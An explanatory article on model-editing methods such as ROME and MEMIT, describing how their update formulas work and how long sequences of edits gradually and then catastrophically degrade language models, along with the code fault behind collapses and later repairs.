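# Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models Edited Many Times

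## How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a model

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes a trained language model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining the model. A language model predicts the next word of a text using billions of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. An editing method changes a small share of these weights and tries to preserve everything else the model can do. Most of the research builds on two methods from 2022. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes one fact into one weight matrix, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) spreads one or many facts over several layers. Both work well on a single fact, but the arithmetic of even one edit contains the start of a problem that grows as edits accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reported that long runs of edits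 first degrade a model gradually and then break it.

People edit models mostly because it is cheaper than training them further. Facts change after training ends, and training also leaves some facts wrong from the start. Continued training on new text could in principle correct both, but Gupta and colleagues point out that it is expensive, that new facts keep appearing, and that models do not memorize their training text perfectly anyway. An edit, by contrast, takes seconds. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by writing the winners of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The edited model favored the new answer on every prompt used for the edits and on 94% of reworded ones.

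### A layer read as a memory

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and updates that vector in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward module multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds the product to the token's vector.

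In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed interpreting the feed-forward module as a memory. In their interpretation, each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and each row of the second is a value. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key; one key, for example, responded to text about television shows. This interpretation is still in use, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

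ROME borrows the idea of keys and values but defines them differently. Its key, k, is the whole vector of activations between the two matrices, and its value, v, is the vector that the second matrix, W, returns for that key. Looking up a fact is then one multiplication, Wk = v. In GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight model used in many early experiments, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600. All the stored pairs share the same weights in W, so a change made for one pair can affect the others.

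### ROME, step by step

The first step is to choose a layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, chose it by a procedure they call causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt about a known fact and stored every internal vector. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. Then they repeated the noisy run with one stored vector put back and measured how much of the right answer's probability recovered. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward modules had a much larger peak effect than attention (6.6 points versus 1.6), and the team chose the feed-forward module of layer 18.

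It is less clear how much the tracing contributes to a good edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between causal localization and editing, and many users skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME to moral judgments using the default layer of an editing toolkit.

ROME next computes the key, a vector k. Suppose the edit changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara, the true location, to Glasgow. ROME feeds the model texts that end in "Gazi University" and records the activations at the last token of the name. These activations depend on the preceding words, so ROME puts short random prefixes before the name and averages the results to get k. (The paper gives the number of prefixes as 50 in the main text and 20 in the appendix.) Averaging helps the edit hold in different contexts somewhat. Without prefixes, the overall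 editing score in GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The third step finds the value before any weights change. ROME treats the output of the chosen module at that token as a free vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each lower an error. The error has two parts. The first is large as long as the model gives "Glasgow" a low probability after "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", with the same kind of random prefixes in front. The second grows if the model's predictions after "Gazi University is a" drift from the original ones, so that the model still treats Gazi University as a university. The vector that results after at most 20 steps is v.

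Only now does ROME touch the matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the old second matrix of the module and W′ is the new one. k is the averaged key, and v is the value just found. Wk is what the old matrix returns for the key, so v − Wk is the error to correct. C, which holds the statistics of other keys, is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over a sample of keys kᵢ that Meng and colleagues drew from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The numerator is a column times a row, which makes a matrix of rank one (hence the name), and the denominator is a single number.

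Among all matrices W′ that satisfy W′k = v exactly, the formula picks the one that least changes the outputs for the sampled keys, measured by the sum of squared changes. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column. Hence W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and substituting this into W′k = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the released code uses k differently from this formula, which affects long runs of edits.

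As an example of the update, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the old memory W returns every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a partly similar key | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

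After the edit, k returns exactly v, and the output for the key at right angles to k is unchanged. The edit also unintentionally changes the third key's output considerably. That key overlaps with k by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the correction. In general, the output for any other key q shifts by v − Wk times the ratio (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

In a real model, C reduces this effect but cannot remove it. C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. However, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, note that for GPT-2 XL the matrix C has an inverse only if the sample contains at least 6,400 independent keys. Such a sample spans the whole space of possible keys, so any change to W must alter the output for at least one of them. ROME minimizes the total disturbance over the sample, but the output for an individual fact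 may still change substantially.

### MEMIT: several layers and a compromise

MEMIT keeps most of ROME's method but edits a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), on the reasoning that many small changes are safer than one large one. It first uses gradient descent to find the vector that would produce the new answer if placed at layer 8. It then edits the layers in order to close the gap between that vector and the current one. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer because each edit changes the input to the layers above.

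The other change is in the constraint. ROME demands W′k = v exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes a sum of squared errors over old and new facts together, and so may miss each new value a little. Within one layer the change to the matrix is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, the columns of R are the corrections that the layer should make for them, and C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys multiplied by a weight λ. In the toy case, with C₀ again the identity, the edited key (1, 0) now returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway to its target, and the bystander (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.3, 1.1), half as far from its old output as under ROME. A larger λ protects old outputs better and writes new facts less firmly. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J.

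For a single fact, the softer constraint makes almost no difference. When Gupta and colleagues compared MEMIT with a corrected version of ROME on one layer of GPT-J, both reached an overall score of 92.34. Unlike ROME's formula, MEMIT's allows many columns in K₁, so one update can write thousands of facts. The softer constraint isn't strictly necessary for this, since the same team derived EMMET, a version of ROME that keeps the exact constraint and still handles up to 10,000 facts at once.

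Researchers usually compare ROME and MEMIT with fine-tuning and MEND (2021). Fine-tuning here means continuing ordinary gradient training on the new fact in a single layer, often with a cap on how far each weight may move. MEND trains a separate network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight change.

### How researchers score an edit

The standard test set is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. In each of its 21,919 records, the edit replaces a true statement with a false one. They chose false statements because these start with a low probability, whereas an editor that writes in a true fact may get credit for something the model had already partly learned. The Gazi University edit is one of the records, and it illustrates the three main scores.

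Efficacy is tested on the prompt used for the edit, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The edit passes if the model now gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on rewordings such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". The neighborhood score uses other subjects that share the old answer, which should remain more probable than the new one. After "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in", for example, the model should still give "Ankara" a higher probability than "Glasgow". Each score is the percentage of cases passed, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a very low score on any one of them pulls it down sharply.

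The neighbors were deliberately chosen to be a hard test for these methods. Subjects that share an answer tend to have similar keys, and the toy example went wrong where keys were similar. The ROME paper reports the following percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
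| Fine-tuning with a cap | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME is the only editor in the table that carries the new fact over to other wordings without heavily damaging neighboring facts. But the test is easier to pass than the percentages suggest, because an edit succeeds if "Glasgow" becomes more likely than "Ankara", even when a third word is still the most likely answer. The scores also don't cover the reverse direction. An editor must write "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as two separate facts.

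### One edit, a batch, a sequence

The figures in the table come from single editing, in which the experimenter writes one fact, runs the tests and restores the original weights before moving to the next record. Batch editing writes several facts in one weight update. Sequential editing makes edits one after another on the same model, without restoring the original weights in between. The two can be combined. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) wrote 10,000 facts as a sequence of batches of 100.

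Early claims about scale depend on whether the edits were made in one batch or sequentially. MEMIT's best-known result, 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J with an efficacy of 98.9%, came from one large batch applied to an unedited model. ROME can write only one fact at a time, so it had to run sequentially in the same comparison, and its scores began to fall at 32 edits. A user who corrects a model as errors come to light must also edit sequentially, whichever method they choose.

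Before 2024, few tests looked closely at models edited many times in sequence, and Gupta and colleagues said they knew of no earlier work that had directly measured what edits do to ordinary tasks such as judging whether a film review is favorable. The closest was a fluency measure, which drops when the model's text becomes repetitive. It was too coarse to detect a loss that 15 volunteers noticed in the ROME paper, when they compared samples of generated text and rated ROME's as somewhat less fluent than that of capped fine-tuning. Restoring the weights after every record hid another effect. ROME's neighborhood score in GPT-2 XL is 2.7 points below that of the unedited model, which looks tolerable when each edit starts from a clean copy, but in a sequence the damage stays in the matrix and carries into the next edit.

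## What long runs of edits did to the models

Gupta and colleagues measured how this damage builds up over hundreds or thousands of sequential edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both base models with no training as chat assistants. They drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and wrote them into the models one fact at a time. They extended one of the samples to 2,000 facts for MEMIT on GPT-J. MEMIT also made its edits one at a time, so any advantage it had over ROME did not come from editing in batches.

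No subject appears twice within a sample, so no edit should change the result of an earlier one. If the model forgets a fact from an earlier edit, a later edit about a different subject has changed that answer.

For each new fact, the team recorded the efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores. Every 10 edits, they also counted how many earlier successful edits the model had lost. About as often, they measured downstream performance on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The model had to judge whether a film review was positive, whether two sentences meant the same thing, whether one statement followed from another, and whether a sentence was acceptable English. Each task had 200 examples, split evenly between the two possible answers, and the prompts included a few worked examples because the base models could not answer without them. The team scored the answers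 with F1, which combines precision and recall. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced set, so a model that scores zero has stopped giving usable answers.

These tests are small, and a shift of a few points on 200 examples may be noise. The absolute score on the task about whether a statement follows from a passage is also hard to interpret, because all three worked examples in the printed prompt have the wrong answer. In one passage, Cyrus takes Babylon without a battle, yet the statement that Babylon surrendered without a battle is labeled "False". Despite these problems, a fall to zero on all four tasks at once is easy to interpret.

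### A slow decline and then a break

Under ROME, almost every new edit succeeded until the model collapsed. Within a few edits, new edits began to fail, the number of forgotten earlier edits rose sharply, and F1 fell to zero on every task. The collapse came after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000 in another. The editor was the same in both, so the choice and order of the facts alone can change the number of edits before collapse about tenfold.

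Gupta and colleagues call the period before the break gradual forgetting and the break catastrophic forgetting. During the gradual phase, the model slowly lost earlier edits, its neighborhood score declined steadily, and its performance on the GLUE tasks fell. One would expect this from the overlap between keys.

After the break, GPT-J could no longer finish a sentence. Given a prompt about the network that aired *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*, it produced "CBS" dozens of times. Given one about the language of Kentucky, it repeated "Finnish" and then produced remarks about Finland. A prompt about the tourist attractions of Toronto's twin city produced a jumble of commas, "and", "is" and "Syrian". In the first two cases, the repeated word is at least of the right kind, a network or a language. The team saw similar failures with MEMIT.

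MEMIT went through the same two phases but lasted longer. It broke GPT-J after about 1,400 edits and GPT2-XL after about 4,000, and these points varied less between samples than ROME's. Before the break, the model forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as under ROME. But MEMIT's success rate was somewhat lower, because some new edits failed even early in the run.

The two baselines, capped fine-tuning and MEND, failed differently. Capped fine-tuning wrote new facts as reliably as ROME, but new facts quickly displaced old ones, so the model held only a handful at any time. Its GLUE scores declined gradually. MEND did worst, with its success rate falling sharply before 100 edits in every sample. By then the model had also lost all earlier edits and scored zero on the four tasks.

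An operator who checked only whether new edits succeeded would have missed much of this damage. On the second sample, where ROME lasted longest, GPT-J's GLUE scores dropped considerably well before the model broke, while new edits were still succeeding. Under MEMIT, GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it broke, but GPT-J kept its GLUE scores fairly steady until the end. The neighborhood score falls from the start, which gives some warning, but an operator can't use it to identify which tasks are failing.

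### The same decline on other tasks and models

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) were running a similar test at the same time. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, they edited GPT-2 XL and two models with 7 billion weights each, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2. They tested the models on eight tasks, including math word problems, dialogue, summarization and picking out names in a text. Each prompt gave an instruction but no worked examples. As ROME edits accumulated, the scores fluctuated a good deal but trended downward.

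Their most dramatic result, reported in the paper's introduction, is that one edit to less than 1% of the weights reduced LLaMA-1's performance to nearly zero on every task. That edit used KN (Knowledge Neurons, 2021), which looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and adds a scaled vector to them. The result shows how fragile a model can be, but ROME and MEMIT do not normally cause this much damage in one edit.

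Gu and colleagues also tested batch editing, which the Berkeley team had left out. With both MEND and MEMIT, performance fell in most cases as the batch grew. Writing all the corrections at once therefore avoids repeated updates but does not prevent the loss of performance.

The two studies used different edits. Gu and colleagues took theirs from zsRE, a dataset of questions and answers. Gupta and colleagues had rejected zsRE after finding that about 70% of successful edits in question form did not carry over to ordinary sentences. For example, after they edited GPT-2 XL to say that Herb Pomeroy attended Harvard, the model answered the question correctly but wrote Oxford when completing a sentence about his college. Gu and colleagues' edits may therefore have added less usable knowledge than CounterFact edits do, yet they still damaged the models. The agreement between the studies is more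 convincing because they share little beyond the editing methods and GPT-2 XL.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the widest test of that year in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, which reports scores at fixed numbers of edits. They applied several editors to Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and other models, again writing CounterFact facts one at a time. One of their measures was MMLU, a large set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions on which random guessing would give a score of about 0.25.

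| Edits | Llama2-7B, ROME | Llama2-7B, MEMIT | Mistral-7B, ROME | Mistral-7B, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| 20 | 0.442 | 0.458 | 0.615 | 0.625 |
| 50 | 0.270 | 0.457 | 0.386 | 0.621 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.443 | 0 | 0.246 |
| 500 | not reported | 0 | not reported | 0 |

After 50 ROME edits, Llama2-7B scored barely above chance. After 100 it scored far below chance, which means it no longer produced a recognizable choice. MEMIT again lasted longer than ROME, but it broke both models before 500 edits, much sooner than it broke GPT-J or GPT2-XL in the Berkeley runs. These figures don't establish how many edits each model can take, because they come from one fixed selection of facts and Gupta and colleagues found a tenfold spread between samples.

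A math word problem illustrates the decline. It asks for a program's total downloads over three months, with 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited Llama2-7B correctly added 60, 180 and 126 to get 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, it still calculated 180 and 126 but left out the first month and answered 306. After 100 edits, it stopped at 126. Under ROME, it answered 9 after 50 edits and gave no intelligible answer after 100. Li and colleagues call this last stage the muting effect. When they made 10,000 edits with each of ROME, MEMIT and a related editor called PMET (2023), the models returned empty strings or random characters for every prompt.

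The word problem also casts doubt on the paper's finding that editing harms different abilities roughly equally. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B had lost about 3% of its MMLU score but nearly a third of its score (from 0.144 to 0.099) on GSM8K, a set of math word problems like this one. The damage may simply show up earlier in long calculations, where an error has more chances to spoil the answer than in a multiple-choice question.

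Robustness also depends on the combination of editing method and model. With PMET, Llama2-7B's performance barely changed after 1,000 edits, but Mistral-7B's fell to zero within 20 edits and GPT2-XL's within 50.

MEND's results are harder to explain. In Li and colleagues' runs, GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B kept their scores through 1,000 MEND edits, whereas in the Berkeley runs MEND ruined GPT2-XL in fewer than 100. The teams used different code, which may explain the difference. Li and colleagues also set out to measure general abilities, not whether the edits worked, so a preserved score does not prove that an editor is safe, since a model would also keep its score if the editor failed to change it.

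### Do larger models resist better?

Li and colleagues' scores do not support their conclusion that, at least under ROME, larger models suffer fewer side effects. If the conclusion is right, the problem might fade as models grow. They based it on Pythia, a family of models built to be comparable across sizes. The table gives results on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, before editing and after only 10 ROME edits.

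| Pythia model | MMLU before | MMLU after 10 edits | BBH before | BBH after 10 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.244 | 0 | 0.074 | 0 |
| 410M | 0.261 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1B | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.254 | 0.005 |
| 2.8B | 0.280 | 0.227 | 0.287 | 0.000 |
| 6.9B | 0.257 | 0.019 | 0.276 | 0 |
| 12B | 0.262 | 0.026 | 0.287 | 0 |

The two smallest models failed completely, which fits the claim. But the 1B and 2.8B models kept most or all of their MMLU score, while the 6.9B and 12B models lost nearly all of theirs. On BBH, every model scored at or near zero. By 50 edits, all six had lost essentially all of their MMLU score too.

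MMLU is a poor test here because every unedited Pythia model scores close to 0.25, the score expected from guessing, so there was little knowledge for the edits to destroy. The score mostly shows whether the model still names one of the options. Under MEMIT, Pythia models of every size stayed near their starting scores through 100 edits. The rows for the 2.8B and 6.9B models are identical in all twelve scores, probably because of a copying error.

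In other comparisons, the larger model failed sooner. Under MEMIT, GPT2-XL lasted to about 4,000 edits, while GPT-J, which is four times larger, lasted to about 1,400. Li and colleagues' GPT2-XL run is consistent with the higher figure, since 1,000 MEMIT edits left most of its scores where they had been, although these were very low to begin with. Llama2-7B survived 20 ROME edits with little loss, whereas the larger Pythia-12B was ruined within 10. Size does not predict resistance in these data, but this doesn't prove that size makes a model more fragile, because the models also differ in their training and in the layers and settings used for editing.

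The same paper's claim that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly has mixed support. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama2-7B had lost less of its MMLU score than the base version, but the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B had fallen to zero while its base model still scored 0.246. The ROME figures for the Llama chat model aren't reliable evidence either way, because they nearly duplicate those of the base model. For example, the chat model's GSM8K score drops from 0.203 to 0.153 after one edit, and 0.153 is exactly what the base model scored at that point. Base-model results were most likely put in the wrong rows.

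Testing a model at intervals during a run of edits shows that damage grows with the number of edits and roughly when the model breaks, but it cannot identify the cause. A longer run moves the weights further from their original values and is also more likely to include an especially harmful fact. Separating these explanations requires other experiments, such as testing a suspected disabling edit on an unedited copy of the model. The runs also provide little evidence about much larger models. The largest model in any of the three studies has 12 billion weights, and the largest that scored well above guessing have about 7 billion.

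### Newer models, same editors

The models in the 2024 studies were already old or small for their time. Results from 2025 suggest that better-trained models also deteriorate, at least at similar sizes. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) edited instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The edits were corrections, not false statements. They supplied the right answers to medical examination questions that the model had answered wrongly. After 50 and 100 sequential edits, the models were tested on material unrelated to medicine. The table gives the percentages for MEMIT in its original form.

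| Model | Test | No edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (math) | 77.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA (factual recall) | 51.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K (math) | 81.9 | 65.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA (factual recall) | 32.4 | 27.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.4 | 79.5 | 77.6 |

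Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed by the first checkpoint. It scored 26% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, which is about what guessing would earn because each question has four possible endings to a short description. Its written answers were nonsense, such as random punctuation. Llama-3.2-3B collapsed in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B declined more gradually and unevenly. By 100 edits it could solve almost no math problems, but its HellaSwag score had dropped by less than three points.

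Chen and colleagues report that ROME also led to collapse, whether they inserted a bare answer, a textbook explanation or reasoning generated by the model itself. The damage in the earlier studies therefore did not depend on the edits being false, and a hospital that used these editors to fix real errors would see it too. The Llama models broke down early, but this does not show that newer models are more fragile than older ones, because the medical edits can involve much longer texts than CounterFact's and the team chose its own layers to edit.

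*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers the loss of the edits themselves. It contains about 311,000 edits built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, across 25 fields from astronomy to law. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran sequences of these edits on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B. For most editors, editing performance declined as the edits accumulated, with similar trends on all three models. ROME fell furthest. They did not test general abilities in these runs, but they showed that the gradual loss of edits seen on CounterFact's narrow set of relations also occurs on a much broader range of facts, and in a model released two years after ROME.

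## Why the models broke, and how far repaired editors get

The sudden break and the slow decline have different causes. A fault in ROME's released code explains the single edits that destroy a model, and a small correction prevents this damage. The slow decline comes from many updates accumulating in the same weights. By 2026, repaired editors had greatly delayed this decline but not stopped it.

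### A single fact can break a model

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a disabling edit depends on damage from earlier edits. They took the facts whose edits had broken the model during their runs and wrote each one into a fresh copy. With ROME, the copy still broke. The edited layer moved an average distance of 3.339 × 10⁻⁴ from its original weights, compared with 8.156 × 10⁻⁷ for a normal edit. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a difference of three orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 400. With MEMIT, the fact that had ended a long run did not break a fresh model.

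The team concluded that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME. Two months later, in *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues found that the fault lay in the released code and not in the method. ROME's formula uses the averaged key k throughout. The code used k in some places and the plain key kᵒ, taken from the prompt without a prefix, in others:

ΔW = (v − Wkᵒ)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀkᵒ)

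With a single key, the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is positive for any nonzero key. With two different keys, it can take any value, and the update becomes very large when it is close to zero.

The effect appears in a toy memory where W and C are again the 2×2 identity matrix, the averaged key is (1, 0), the plain key is (0.02, 1), and the target value is (1, 1). The mixed formula then divides by 0.02.

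| Keys in the formula | New output for the plain key | New output for an unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as in the released code | (1, 1) | (30, 0.8) |
| Plain key throughout | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.8) |
| Averaged key throughout | (0.02, 1.02) | (0.6, 1.4) |

The mixed update hits its target exactly, so the edit counts as a success, but it also multiplies part of every other output by 50. MEMIT inverts the matrix C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ, which the large C₀ term keeps far from zero, so its formula has no single number that can vanish in this way. This probably explains MEMIT's resistance better than the Berkeley team's conjecture that spreading an edit over several layers makes it more stable.

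### Why only some facts do it

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mix-up and asked why it ruins so few edits. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for disabling edits and 9.60 for normal ones. The numerator differed much less, with an average norm of 168.55 for disabling edits and 79.91 for normal ones. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives an update of about 4,200 for a disabling edit and about 8 for a normal one, a factor of roughly 500. The same calculation for GPT-J gives about 500. These are only ratios of averages, but they are close to the factor of 400 that the Berkeley team measured in the weights.

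The denominator nearly vanishes when the subject is the first token of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the facts whose edits disable the model have a one-word subject at the start, as in "Minecraft, created by". These models process text from left to right, so the first token's key depends on that token alone, and it lies far from the keys of later tokens. A random prefix moves the subject out of first position, so the averaged key is ordinary, while the plain key, computed without a prefix, remains an outlier.

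Yang and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first tokens of harmless prompts had the same unusual keys, and the keys of the disabling subjects became normal once some text preceded them. The encoder of T5-3B, in which every token can attend to every other, showed no such difference. Position encoding also plays a part, but giving the first token the position encoding of the second did not prevent every collapse.

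Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B avoid the problem because their software puts a special start token before every text, so the subject never comes first. When that token was removed, these models collapsed as well. Llama2-7B also has a few facts of its own that disable it when edited. Their subjects end in a period, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and the cause is still unknown.

### How common disabling facts are

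In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) counted how many facts could each break a model in a single edit. They used ROME to write each fact in CounterFact into three models, restoring the model after each edit. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, was above 1,000. The unedited models score between 37 and 68. Of the 21,919 facts, 77 broke GPT-2 XL, 85 broke GPT-J and 21 broke Llama2-7B. Many broke more than one model, so the three lists contain 107 different facts.

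These counts can explain the tenfold spread in the Berkeley runs, although neither team makes the calculation. If 85 of 21,919 facts disable GPT-J, the first one in a random sequence comes after about 260 edits on average. By chance alone, it would fall between the 13th and the 770th edit in nine sequences out of ten.

Yang and colleagues then edited each model sequentially with the 107 hard facts and, separately, with 107 normal ones. Almost every combination of editor and model collapsed on the hard facts in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT did not break GPT-2 XL, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded. It did break the other models, so a sequence of hard facts can cause a collapse under MEMIT even though a single one did not in the Berkeley test. The table shows Llama2-7B after 107 edits. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and Natural Questions tests factual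 knowledge.

| Llama2-7B | Perplexity | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.25 | 0.571 | 0.681 | 0.186 |
| ROME, normal facts | 37.5 | 0.566 | 0.673 | 0.173 |
| MEMIT, normal facts | 99.8 | 0.475 | 0.492 | 0.012 |
| ROME, hard facts | 1.19 × 10¹¹ | 0.261 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT, hard facts | 68,500 | 0.255 | 0 | 0.001 |

On normal facts, ROME left Llama2-7B almost intact and MEMIT did real harm. Li and colleagues had found the reverse. In their tests, 100 ROME edits ruined the model and 100 MEMIT edits hardly affected it. An unlucky choice of facts probably doesn't explain the difference. The dataset has 21 disabling facts, so a random 100 would include one only about 9% of the time, and Li and colleagues saw ROME fail just as early on Mistral-7B. A difference in setup, such as the choice of layers or a missing start token, seems more plausible, but this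 is a guess. Until someone repeats both runs with the same code, neither supports a firm limit for ROME on this model.

### What the corrected code achieves

Gupta and colleagues repaired ROME in two ways. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, as originally intended, and p-ROME uses the plain key everywhere. The team wrote 5,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, one after another.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
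|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

The original code's scores are worse than they look, because each test compares only two words and a model that has lost all knowledge of the subject still passes about half the time. With r-ROME, the sudden collapse no longer occurred, but editing still damaged neighboring facts. The neighborhood score was 80.6 when the team restored the model after every edit and 59.5 after the sequence of edits. The paper's main text describes editing "without loss of performance", but its limitations section says that performance on ordinary tasks still declines at scale and that the updates keep growing.

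With the correction, the editor also fails to implant most of the hard facts. Yang and colleagues made the same repair under the name C-ROME. It kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity at about 71 or below, where the original code had pushed it as high as 26,000. But it implanted only 5% of GPT-2 XL's hard facts, 31% of GPT-J's and 19% of Llama2-7B's. These edits fail because an update built on the averaged key barely changes the output for a plain key far from it, as the last row of the toy table shows.

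When the team put a random prefix before the test prompts, success rose to 100% for both GPT models and 91% for Llama2-7B. Success on reworded prompts stayed between 17% and 33%. Users can't be expected to put random text before their questions, so with C-ROME, edits of these hard facts mostly fail instead of breaking the model. This barely affects average scores, because hard facts make up less than 0.5% of CounterFact.

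### Overconfident edits and growing weights

The gradual decline remains after the code fault is fixed. The first Berkeley paper noted that the edited layer's weights drift steadily away from their original values, and suggested that the other layers eventually cannot use its output. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, by Gupta and colleagues, identified two more specific problems.

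One cause is overconfidence. The search for the value v continues long after the new answer has become the most likely one. Before editing, Llama-3-8B gives facts it recalls correctly an average probability of 0.49. After editing, it gave the edited facts an average of 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.99 with EMMET, the batch version of ROME. The team therefore stops the search as soon as the new answer is the most likely next word in every context used for the edit. This lowered MEMIT's average to 0.41 and cut the time per edit from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds.

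The other problem is the norm of the edited matrices, which rose with every update. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, it had grown more than tenfold. The model adds up the outputs of its modules, so a layer with much larger outputs outweighs the others. The new facts still reach the model's output, but the rest of the model has little influence on it. After those edits, the five edited layers accounted for about 85% of the summed norm of all module outputs, and layer 8 alone for almost 40%.

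The team's editor, ENCORE, combines early stopping with a penalty on the size of the change. It chooses the new matrix W′ that minimizes

λₚ Σ‖W′k₀ − Wk₀‖² + Σ‖W′kₑ − vₑ‖² + λₙ‖W′ − W‖²

The first two terms are MEMIT's objective, where k₀ stands for ordinary keys, and kₑ and vₑ stand for the keys and values of the new facts. The last term is new and sums the squares of all changes to the weights. The solution is still a single formula, the same as MEMIT's except that λₙ times the identity matrix is added before the inversion.

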